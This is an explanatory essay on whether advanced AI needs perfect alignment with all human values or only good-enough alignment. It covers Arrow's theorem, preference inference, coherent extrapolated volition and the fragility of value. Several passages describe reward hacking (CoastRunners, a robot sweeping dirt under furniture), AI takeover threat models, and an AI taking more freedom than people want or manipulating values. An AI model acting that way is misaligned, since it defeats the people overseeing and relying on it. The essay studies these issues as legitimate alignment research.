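# Good-enough alignment of advanced AI and perfect alignment with all human values

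## The two targets and how they differ

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. The worry behind it is older than the field. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He did not say how closely the two purposes have to match.

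An alignment target is what an AI system is meant to match or bring about. This section compares two targets for a future AI system that is far more capable than any person and has a large influence on the world. Perfect alignment means that the AI's aims match the values of all humans without error, under some stated way of combining those values. Good-enough alignment means any weaker standard that permits some mismatch, and the version in dispute is AI that leads to a future most people judge good.

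Hardly anyone argues that alignment must be perfect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everybody. Yet the book's online supplement, under the heading *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, grants that imperfect alignment could still produce excellent long-term results if designers knew enough to build in some tolerance for error. But it denies that a "mostly aligned" AI would produce a mostly acceptable future. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time today might still cause a catastrophe. The disagreement is therefore about how much mismatch, and what kind, people can tolerate.

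### A cleaning robot

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes a cleaning robot whose designers check only for visible dirt, because looking under every surface takes too long. A value function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. The owner wants a clean home, so the owner's value function gives a low number to a home with dirt under the sofa. The robot works on a proxy, visible dirt, which is an imperfect stand-in for what the owner values. The robot is aligned to the extent that it pursues the states the owner values. Optimisation pressure is how strongly it pushes the home towards the states its proxy ranks highest.

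Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, put these ideas into mathematics. They write $f$ for the human value function, $g$ for the AI's, and $k$ for its optimising power. At $k=0$ the AI changes nothing. As $k$ grows, probability gathers on the states that $g$ scores highest. One rule with this behaviour, for a finite set of states with starting probabilities $p$, is

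$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

Some invented numbers show what the rule does to the robot's owner. Let the home have three possible states, equally likely at the start:

- The robot leaves the dirt alone (owner's value 0.2, proxy 0).
- It cleans properly but misses a few visible specks (owner's value 1, proxy 0.9).
- It pushes all the dirt under the furniture (owner's value 0.1, proxy 1).

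With the proxy held fixed, the owner's expected value is 0.43 when there is no optimisation. It rises to 0.48 at $k=2$, because proper cleaning becomes more likely and doing nothing less likely, then falls to 0.34 at $k=10$ and 0.11 at $k=50$. The regret at $k=50$, which is the value lost by following the proxy instead of the true value function, is about 0.89.

### Aligned with what?

The best-known version of the contrast between modest and ambitious targets comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel divides the problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine, and a normative part, which values to encode. Within the normative part, he distinguishes minimalist from maximalist value alignment. The minimalist version ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes. The maximalist version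 matches AI to the correct or best scheme of human values, across a society or the whole world.

Gabriel thinks the minimalists are right that optimising for almost any single metric could turn out badly for people. But he doubts whether they aim high enough, because an AI could be safe and reliable and still leave the world far from what is best, or from what people truly desire. This objection is about lost value, so someone could accept it and still think the minimalist target perfectly safe. His maximalism is also not quite the same as perfect alignment, since the best scheme of values might differ from the values people now hold.

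He also lists six things an AI could be aligned with, and much of his case for each rests on the problems with the one before it.

An AI aligned with *instructions* does what its operator literally says. King Midas came to grief because his wish was granted literally. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that learned to maximise its score circled collecting points and never finished the race. An AI aligned with *expressed intentions* does what the operator means, but people can mean foolish or cruel things. *Revealed preferences*, those shown by a person's behaviour, can guide an AI when it has no instructions. But they are a poor guide, because people choose things that harm them, have preferences about how their neighbours should live, and may learn to want very little if they have long been deprived.

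*Ideal preferences* are the ones a person would have if rational and well informed. They rule out mistakes but not malice, because a rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody. *Interests*, meaning what is objectively good for a person, address the problem of self-harm. But theft may be in someone's interest, and that doesn't entitle them to steal. The last object is *values*, where the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Values can include justice, animals and future generations, which the other objects tend to miss. They also raise the hardest question of whose beliefs about value should count. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moralities could all accept.

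Perfect alignment requires an AI to match people's values, to do so for every human, and to make no errors. A weaker target might relax any of these requirements. An AI that follows one person's instructions flawlessly relaxes the first two, while an AI that roughly promotes everyone's interests relaxes the first and third.

People also disagree about what they are trying to align. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in the position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation between $x$ and $y$, and find that researchers choose different things for both. Some compare a model's measurable behaviour on tasks with its developers' intentions. Others compare the effects of AI systems, as society uses them, with an outside moral standard. Another group cares about what a future, much more capable AI would optimise for, and whether that would lead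 it to take control from humans.

These concerns can conflict. Work that stops a chatbot from inventing facts reduces misinformation, but it also makes the system more competent, which worries people who fear a takeover. Jha and colleagues grant that some projects, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, address several concerns at once, but they have found no published argument that the aims are compatible in general. Some of the disagreement over "good enough" may arise because people have different $x$ in mind. An engineer thinking of a deployed chatbot has good reason to tolerate small flaws, but a theorist thinking of a superintelligence's goals may have none.

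### What the AI is like and what kind of future results

Perfect alignment is a property of an AI system, while "a future most people judge good" describes an outcome. The two targets therefore differ in kind, not only in degree, and inferring either one from the other requires an argument.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that whether a system is aligned should be judged separately from its outcomes. If every bad result counts as proof of misalignment, the word comes to mean failure in general and nobody can test for it. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by what people knew and wanted then, the system was aligned. If transformers later did severe harm, a test based on outcomes would reclassify the system as misaligned decades after it was built.

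An imperfectly aligned AI can bring about a good result. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI sets the switches for two approaching trains. The humans assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 to only the second train turning, 0.4 to only the first turning, and 0 to both turning, because then they crash. An AI that swaps the two middle values is wrong about half of the states, but it will still send both trains straight ahead, however powerful it becomes. In the researchers' own example, the AI agrees with the humans about three of the four states but gives the crash a value of 1, so it crashes the trains despite making fewer errors. The result here depends on which states the AI values wrongly. The example proves that imperfect alignment can be good enough in principle, though the future of the world is far more complex than four states, and designers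 can't choose which mistakes their systems make.

The opposite case involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines as AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of thinking. Suppose an AGI faithfully pursues the goals of operators who want to rule everyone else. It is well aligned in the narrow sense common among AI researchers, since it tries to do what its users want, and the result could be a permanent dictatorship. Misalignment would have hindered the dictators, because they could not have relied on the AGI.

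A defender of perfect alignment can fairly reply that this AI matched the values of only a few people, when the target was everyone's. That answers the dictator example, but an AI that shared everyone's values could still contribute to a bad outcome because it lacked information. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding, and agreement about values would not have revealed that beforehand.

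Harm can also come from many AI systems in combination. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a society which no longer needs human labour or participation could drift away from human interests even if each AI in it correctly follows its own local goals. There is a little experimental support for the general idea. In a 2026 study cited by Großmann, Shen and colleagues built organisations out of several AI agents, using models trained to follow written ethical principles. These organisations met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. As Großmann concedes, no work of this kind shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so it is stronger evidence against assuming that aligned agents will be safe together than against perfect alignment.

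### Four weaker targets

Some writers choose a weaker target because they think the strong one is out of reach. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, a paper on robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice. Whoever picks the values may not represent everyone. A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, and a long one may contradict itself. Values change, and a machine may fail to learn all the exceptions. They ask instead when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. Nobody can build a playground where no child ever falls, but builders can keep the falls short and the ground soft. Similarly, the risk that remains with a robot should be limited and justified, and people should be able to revise their assessment of it.

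Großmann doubts that rare failures stay small. One failure in a million uses means a thousand failures in a billion uses, and AI systems may also copy a fault or face competition that rewards it. This is a good reason not to judge a system by its failure rate alone. It is a weaker objection to the playground standard, which already takes into account how bad each failure is, unless failures start to cause one another.

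Other weaker targets go beyond keeping accidents tolerable. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets two goals. The first is safety, which means avoiding a "loss of control" in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. He counts the problem as solved when people achieve both, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely draw on those agents' main useful abilities. He does not require that the AIs have perfect motives, that safety last forever, or that anyone use the benefits well. He says a totalitarian regime could put the AI to bad uses without violating his definition.

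The table sets out four targets, roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Target | What it asks for | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Humanity survives and keeps AI systems from seizing control; not building superintelligent agents at all is one way to do it | The benefits of AI may never arrive |
| Safe instruction-following | AI tries to do what its operator wants (intent alignment) and accepts correction; close to what Carlsmith calls solving the problem | Operators may want terrible things |
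| A future most people judge good | The world turns out in a way that a majority endorses | A minority may fare badly, and much better futures may go unrealised |
| A future near the best possible | The world achieves a large share, such as half or nine-tenths, of the value of the best feasible future | Most people may not share the standard that makes it best |

An AI can meet a more demanding target without meeting a less demanding one. For example, an AI that takes no instructions from anyone could, in principle, produce a future that nearly everyone likes. Similarly, a future that is close to the best according to some theory of value might seem unpleasant to most people.

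Someone also has to decide what counts as meeting each target. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) proposes replacing the question of whether an AI is aligned with whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He points out that a system can be transparent and very good at its task while serving one group at the expense of another. He concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, which institutions must keep managing. One can accept his question without accepting that conclusion, since engineers also need to know what "enough" means.

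### When a target is coherent

A weaker target is worth arguing for only if it is coherent, which in this dispute means passing three tests.

A target must have a definite meaning, so that facts can settle whether an AI or a future meets it, at least in the clear cases. "A future most people judge good" leaves open which people judge, when they judge, and how much they know at the time. These questions may well have answers, but someone has to choose among them.

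Good-enough alignment is a separate target only if an AI can achieve it without being perfectly aligned. If a powerful AI could safely optimise only the exact human value function, the two targets would be the same. The railway AI with two values swapped is good enough without being perfect, because its trains arrive even though its values are wrong. The two camps disagree largely about whether something similar is possible for a much more powerful AI in a world with vastly more than four states.

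The target must also be able to guide decisions about whether to train an AI, release it or shut it down, so a verdict fifty years later comes too late. Großmann's imaginary inventor of the transformer shows why this is difficult for any target that consists of a future. The people deciding need evidence, at the time, about how that future will probably look to those who judge it. Perfect alignment is not obviously easier to use as a guide, since nobody can tell by inspecting an AI whether it matches the values of eight billion people.

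## What perfect alignment with everyone's values would require

An AI can match the values of all humans only if each person has definite values, somebody (perhaps the AI itself) can find out what they are, and there is a correct way to combine them into one set of aims. Those aims must also stay correct as people change. An AI could meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, it might know exactly what each person wants and still have no right way to settle their disagreements.

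### Whether people have definite values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values. These papers use preferences as a stand-in, often just a record of which of two answers a person picked. Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations from four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, so their sample probably leans towards methods that use preferences.

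A person's values are hard to write down. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives the example of a shopper choosing a product, who may care about price, safety, beauty, sustainability and the effort of getting it home. The list grows the longer the shopper thinks about it. Even with only 24 criteria, the shopper could not say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times as much. Heylighen adds that people don't know they hold many of their values, and concludes that nobody can specify a complete value function for realistic decisions. But people can recognise a face they can't describe, and Heylighen himself thinks language models absorb human values from human writing. The difficulty of listing values therefore does not prove that people have no definite values.

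Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite survey research in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a famous puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. If a person's answer changes only because the questions were reordered, it is not obvious which answer an AI should match.

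The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks "human values" has a natural and precise meaning, and he compares it to the word "tree". People may disagree about whether a log or a sprouting acorn is a tree, but the word still refers to a real pattern in the world, because someone who examines a few trees learns things that are true of the rest. Similarly, a statistician can state the exact mean and spread of a cluster of data even if a few points at its edge could belong to a different cluster. Wentworth thinks that what a person wants is also an exact pattern, even though some questions about it have ambiguous answers. An AI that aimed at this pattern would be perfectly aligned even if it understood the pattern incompletely, because further evidence would keep improving its understanding.

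This is a serious reply to the argument that values don't exist because some cases are fuzzy, but it depends on there being one pattern to find. Two intelligent learners might classify the same person's habit differently, one as something the person wants and the other as a lapse. The better concept of a tree gives better predictions, but it is less clear that prediction can settle what somebody wants. Wentworth also sets aside disagreements between people, so even if he is right that one person's values are a definite target, everyone's values together may not be.

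### Inferring values from behaviour

Suppose Maya eats a slice of cake every evening. The obvious explanation is that she likes cake, but she might instead hate it and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants, or not care about it and eat it out of habit. All three predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann turn this into a theorem. They write $\pi$ for a person's policy, meaning what the person does in every situation, and $R$ for the reward function, which gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, laziness and bias. The three are related by

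$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees $\pi$ and wants to know $R$. But every reward function is compatible with $\pi$, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ no matter what the person wants. So even perfect knowledge of what Maya would do in every situation doesn't rule out any account of what she wants. Guessing wrong may have serious consequences. Whatever an AI does on her behalf, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

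The proof is trivial, as they say. Scientists face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The paper's surprising claim is that this doesn't help here. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, then "Maya wants $R$ and pursues it with planner $p$" is about as simple as "Maya wants the opposite of $R$ and pursues it with the opposite of $p$", because reversing both takes very little extra code. The silly explanations are among the simplest. A realistic one has to include the exact size of every human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. This argument is less secure than the theorem, because it depends on the choice of programming language and the case that realistic explanations are complex is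 mostly informal.

Asking Maya what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answers are behaviour too. The AI would need to assume something about when people report their wants accurately. Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that humans could not have learned these from observation alone. They hope an AI with a few such assumptions could work out the rest from data.

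An AI that shared the common-sense view of Maya would serve her well, which would be enough for many purposes. Perfect alignment would also require the assumptions behind that view to be free of error, and those assumptions vary. In research from 1984 that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. When two cultures disagree about whether someone acted on a wish or a weakness, observing more of that person's behaviour may never settle the disagreement.

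### Combining many people's values

Suppose an AI knows what everybody wants. Three people own a valley, and the AI must decide whether to leave it as forest, farm it or build a town. Anna ranks forest first, then farm, then town. Ben ranks farm first, then town, then forest. Chloe ranks town first, then forest, then farm.

Anna and Chloe prefer forest to farm, and Anna and Ben prefer farm to town. If majority preferences were consistent, most of the owners would also prefer forest to town, but Ben and Chloe prefer town to forest. Whichever option the AI picks, two of the three owners would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

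The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, he asked which procedures can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting these conditions:

- The procedure works for any combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
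- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With two or more people and at least three options, no procedure meets all of Arrow's conditions. Some political scientists conclude that "the will of the people" is an illusion, in which case no AI could be aligned with it. But Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements and accepted that a procedure need not always satisfy every one. The last condition is the easiest to doubt. Without it, an AI could give an option two points for each first place and one for each second, though in the valley this produces a three-way tie.

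Arrow's procedures also ignore how strongly people feel. He left this out deliberately, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If it does make sense, the cycle disappears. Here are some invented strengths of preference that fit the three rankings:

| Option | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Farm | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
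| Town | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The farm wins. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a general argument for adding up in this way. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the collective preferences obey them too. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the collective preference is indifferent as well. Then, apart from a constant, the collective value function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

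$$W(x)=\sum_i a_i\,u_i(x)$$

The theorem does not determine the weights $a_i$. Chloe could double all her numbers and still make the same choices, but the forest would then win with 26. To choose the weights, someone has to judge how Chloe's 10 compares with Anna's. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities, and that a group should treat risk as a rational individual would. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this last assumption in 1967. If two people are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine, many of us would toss a coin for it. Under a sum with equal weights, the coin toss is no better than giving the dose to one of them outright.

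People do roughly compare strengths of feeling whenever they share things out among their children or friends. In the valley, rough comparisons are enough to rule out the town. Raising Chloe's numbers by 20 percent swaps the order of the farm and the forest, which were nearly level, but leaves the town far behind. An AI that only had to avoid a bad choice could tolerate that error, but one that always had to find the best choice would need the exact weights, and nobody has proposed a way to measure them. Present methods do not solve this problem. Großmann cites 2024 work by Ge and colleagues showing that standard ways of turning many people's preferences into a reward for training AI can violate basic axioms of consistency.

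Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, partly because an AI might be able to compare how strong people's preferences are. He is more worried by results from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how many people should exist and how well off they should be. One of these results, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows, with numbers added for illustration. It starts with a million people who all have wonderful lives, at a welfare of 100.

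1. Raise them all to 101, and add a vast number of people whose lives are just worth living, at 1. This makes nobody worse off and adds only lives worth living, so the result seems no worse.
2. Level everyone to 2. If the added group was large enough, this seems at least as good, because a few lose and vastly more gain.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.

It follows that a vast population at 3 is better than a million people at 100. But most people also believe that some population with wonderful lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the million at 100 are such a population, the four judgements contradict one another.

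A single person can hold all four judgements in this example, so the difficulty would remain even if an AI had only one human to match. Eckersley argues that having the AI learn from human feedback doesn't help either, because a human supervisor who compares the populations two at a time will make choices that form a cycle. Some philosophers resolve the conflict by accepting that the vast population is better. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that or any other solution into an AI while people are so uncertain about them.

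He proposes giving AI systems uncertain objectives instead. One kind is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a circle must be left undecided, because if only one were, the others would determine it. The other kind assigns probabilities to comparisons. Any complete ranking must violate at least one of the $n$ judgements in the circle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be $1/n$ or more. In the example above, at least one of the four judgements must have at least a 25 percent chance of being violated.

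An AI with gaps in its ranking of outcomes could still be perfectly aligned in one sense, if human values have the same gaps. But it could not use those values to decide what to do when it reached a gap. Eckersley suggests it might do nothing, ask a human or choose at random, but admits that none of these is ideal.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Many disagreements come from ignorance or haste, and might go away if people understood more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him.

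Beyond correcting factual errors, the full proposal would have the AI estimate what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had grown up further together. To do this, the AI would model people's minds and how they influence one another. Yudkowsky expected three kinds of difficulty: the prediction may be uncertain ("spread"), a person's wishes may contradict one another ("muddle"), and the extrapolated wish may be hard to explain to the person as they are now ("distance").

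The AI would then look for agreement among the extrapolated wishes. It would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might override a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. It would also need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about.

When people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI does not force them into agreement. If humanity's future choices are hard to predict, it leaves the options open and waits. It may find that there is nothing humanity "wants" in this sense, and then the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another plausible definition of "want", but only about three in all, since with more they could keep trying until they got an answer they liked. A "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and shut the AI down,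 but could not edit the result.

This deals well with Fred's mistake about the boxes, but it does not remove the earlier problems. To extrapolate Fred, the AI has to separate his wishes from his errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed it cannot do from his behaviour alone. To weigh the 10 percent against the 60 percent, it has to compare how strongly different people hold their preferences. Yudkowsky also accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable end points, so the procedure may not give an AI a single answer to match. He is content with that as long as each end point is a nice place to live.

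It also doesn't guarantee that everyone does well. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that a selfish 80 percent would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He refuses to add a bill of rights to stop them, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on the world. Anyone who thinks certain rights hold whatever the majority wants will find this unacceptable.

The original text on coherent extrapolated volition is less strict than people often assume when they treat the idea as the model of an exact target. Yudkowsky writes that the programmers should try to get the first version right, but that it need not be perfect because it can rewrite itself. He guesses that humanity would want the AI to satisfice, meaning to choose something that meets a threshold without looking for the best. It would give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave people to decide their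 own future. He also warned readers that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

### Values that the AI can change

People keep changing while an AI works out what they would want, and the AI may be one of the causes. Großmann argues that human values define no unique, static target. Someone has to choose what kind of values count, someone has to discover them, and the values themselves change. Even a narrow task involves a choice. When researchers removed bias from a language system in 2016, they had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes. They broke the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

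Changing values don't by themselves rule out perfect alignment, because an AI could follow them as they change. A harder case is what Großmann calls "performative target shift", in which an AI's actions change the values that people later use to judge it. He suggests that as people get used to AI, they may slowly become happier to let it act on its own. If an AI takes more freedom in 2026 than people want it to have, but its users are glad by 2040 that it did, then the same behavior was misaligned by the standards of 2026 and aligned by those of 2040.

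The target could be people's present values, but that would lock in today's moral mistakes. If later values count, the AI can succeed by persuading people to like what it does. A third option is to use the values people would have had without the AI, which requires guessing how those values would have developed. Each of these targets is fairly definite, but no fact about human values determines which to choose. Großmann's argument therefore seems stronger against a unique target than against a definite one.

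Wentworth would describe some of this change as learning. On his view, people who revise their ideas about what they want are finding out about something that was already there. An AI should then welcome discoveries and avoid causing distortions. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to tell the two apart. They say an AI manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by their own reward function. But the AI must already know the reward function to apply this test. Others would look for a fair procedure instead of the right values, but Großmann replies that they would then have to define fairness.

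### Choosing without an ideal

If perfect alignment has no single definition, neither does "close to perfect", because an AI might be close to one defensible account of everyone's values and far from another. This matters less where the accounts agree. On nearly all of them, for example, a flourishing world is better than an extinct one. But in general, "good enough" needs its own definition, such as a threshold or a comparison with an available alternative, rather than just meaning "close to perfect".

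The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defended comparisons of this sort in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argues, in the summary of his critic Valentini, that knowing what a perfectly just society looks like is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging which of two societies is more just. Kamm reports in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen draws a comparison with art, where we don't need to know the perfect picture to decide whether a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh. Knowing it might not help much either, since the two could fall short of it in different ways. Sen also accepts that a ranking may be incomplete, and he would rather remove injustices that people can recognise than pursue perfect justice.

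The same approach could guide decisions about AI. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, notes that an ordering from less just to more just would be enough for practical choices, without a line between the just and the unjust. A laboratory deciding whether to release a system could compare releasing it with waiting, without settling what the best possible system would be. It would still need a standard for the comparison, and people would still disagree about some cases. Sen compares societies that people have lived in or can readily imagine, while a very powerful AI could offer futures unlike any of them. It is also unclear whether a majority can sensibly judge a whole future.

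When an ideal is out of reach, trying to satisfy as many of its conditions as possible can be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956 with their theory of the second best. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, which criticises how the theory is used, explains that if two or more of the conditions for an efficient economy fail, restoring one of them is not guaranteed to help. Adding another failure might even be an improvement. In a standard example, breaking up a polluting monopoly increases competition, which the ideal requires, but may also increase production and therefore pollution.

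*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from economic policy to the choice of moral and political principles. The theorem could also apply to AI. The ideal AI understands what people value and acts energetically on their behalf. An AI that lacks both qualities does very little. If its designers make it energetic without giving it that understanding, it meets one more of the ideal's conditions but becomes much more dangerous.

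The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out a limit to this reasoning. If each possible state of the world is described by the things in it that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, then the best state people can reach is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. People would still have to weigh one good against another to judge which state is closest. Health and freedom may be goods of this kind, but an AI's energy is not, because its worth depends on what the AI does with it. So although a future with a little more health and freedom than another is probably better, an AI that shares one more feature with the ideal AI may well be worse.

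## The case that AI values must be almost exactly right

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that an AI that shares nearly all human values could be about as bad as one that shares none. The claim, now known as the fragility of value, is that a powerful AI that strongly optimises slightly wrong values will produce a world that is nearly worthless by human standards.

### The 2009 argument

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky writes that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the minds that shape it have inherited human morals reliably and in detail.

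Yudkowsky expects some readers to find this narrow-minded. They may imagine a galaxy of creatures who look nothing like us and pursue goals we can't understand, and think it would be a fine future. He agrees that it would, and he and Soares still describe their values as broadly cosmopolitan in the supplement to their 2025 book, under the heading *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. But he thinks people who picture this galaxy give its inhabitants several human traits without noticing. They assume the creatures are conscious, enjoy things, learn, and don't repeat themselves forever. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, would just fill the universe with paperclips.

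His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Good things come to exist because somebody who values them works to create them.
2. Human values have many parts, and the loss of certain single parts would ruin the future even if all the others survived.
3. Evolution produced those parts in humans, and most possible minds would lack them.
4. A mind that lacks one of them has no reason to acquire it.

If such a mind controls the future, then the future is worthless and nobody is left who would want to repair it.

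Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has every human value except the dislike of repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second AI values the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about. It feels over and over that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but never does either. A third values everything humans value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but there is nobody to enjoy them. He is not sure this last case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

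A superintelligent mind wouldn't notice that it was making a mistake, because it would judge by its own values, and by those it would be doing very well. Yudkowsky argues that successful minds wouldn't all share human boredom either, because only some of it is useful to any mind. A mind that must choose between trying new things and repeating the best thing it has found should explore for a while and then mostly repeat. The human wish for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of our evolution.

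These examples don't show that an AI's values must be almost exactly right, because each one removes a whole value rather than getting it slightly wrong or giving it 10 percent too much weight. Yudkowsky also accepts that only some losses would be fatal. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these. If so, an AI could get many human values wrong and still leave a future worth having.

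Yudkowsky goes further in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. He thinks that if someone has an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value of the resulting future "falls off rapidly".

The best argument Carlsmith has found for this stronger claim is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Two value functions may agree about all the states of the world that people normally encounter, but a very powerful AI searches a far larger range of states, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the state that is best by the AI's values will probably be no better by ours than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not call this a proof, because it leaves unexplained when and why the agreement fails. The agreement need not fail at all. If an AI gives nearly the right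 value to every possible state, the state it rates highest will be nearly as good by our values as the best one possible.

### The 2025 argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reaches its bleak conclusion by a different route. The main premises are roughly these:

1. Developers grow AIs by training them, and training rewards behaviour. It leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce the rewarded behaviour.
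2. A much more capable AI will have options that never came up in training, and the options its drives favour most will not include flourishing people.
3. At least one drive in a large mixture will be open-ended, so the AI could always use a little more matter and energy.
4. A superintelligent AI could easily take control, after which people could not stop it or correct it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that an AI could take control easily and permanently. If that claim is false, an AI with strange drives is a faulty product that its makers can withdraw.

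Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs will have alien motives, but he doubts that this dooms everyone. An open-ended drive gives an AI some reason to take over, but the same AI may have stronger reasons not to, such as an aversion to breaking rules or a fear of what happens if it fails. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore those reasons only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI. Carlsmith rejects that assumption, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. He would rather aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, which he thinks leaves more room for error.

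Carlsmith also has some doubts about the strange drives. Natural selection could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. An AI trained on human writing, by contrast, learns early on what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean. It could understand these ideas without caring about them, but training can at least make use of them. He also complains that people who treat each bizarre chatbot episode as evidence that alignment is hard seldom treat the many ordinary ones as evidence that it is easy.

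Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour today is little evidence of what an AI will do once it can reshape the world. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they describe an AI with drives a bit like curiosity and a love of conservation. Observers might call it humane, but as a superintelligence it might pursue its odd curiosity without any consciousness and preserve a version of humanity edited to suit itself. People who love nature might similarly edit it to remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

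The book depends less on fragility than the 2009 essay did. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a private explanation from Yudkowsky, who expects an AI whose values look roughly right in training but turn out to be quite different outside it. Yudkowsky thinks present techniques are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and honour but not about music and freedom. Someone could therefore think that a wide range of values would be good enough and still accept the book's conclusion, because they doubt that developers can give an AI values even within that range.

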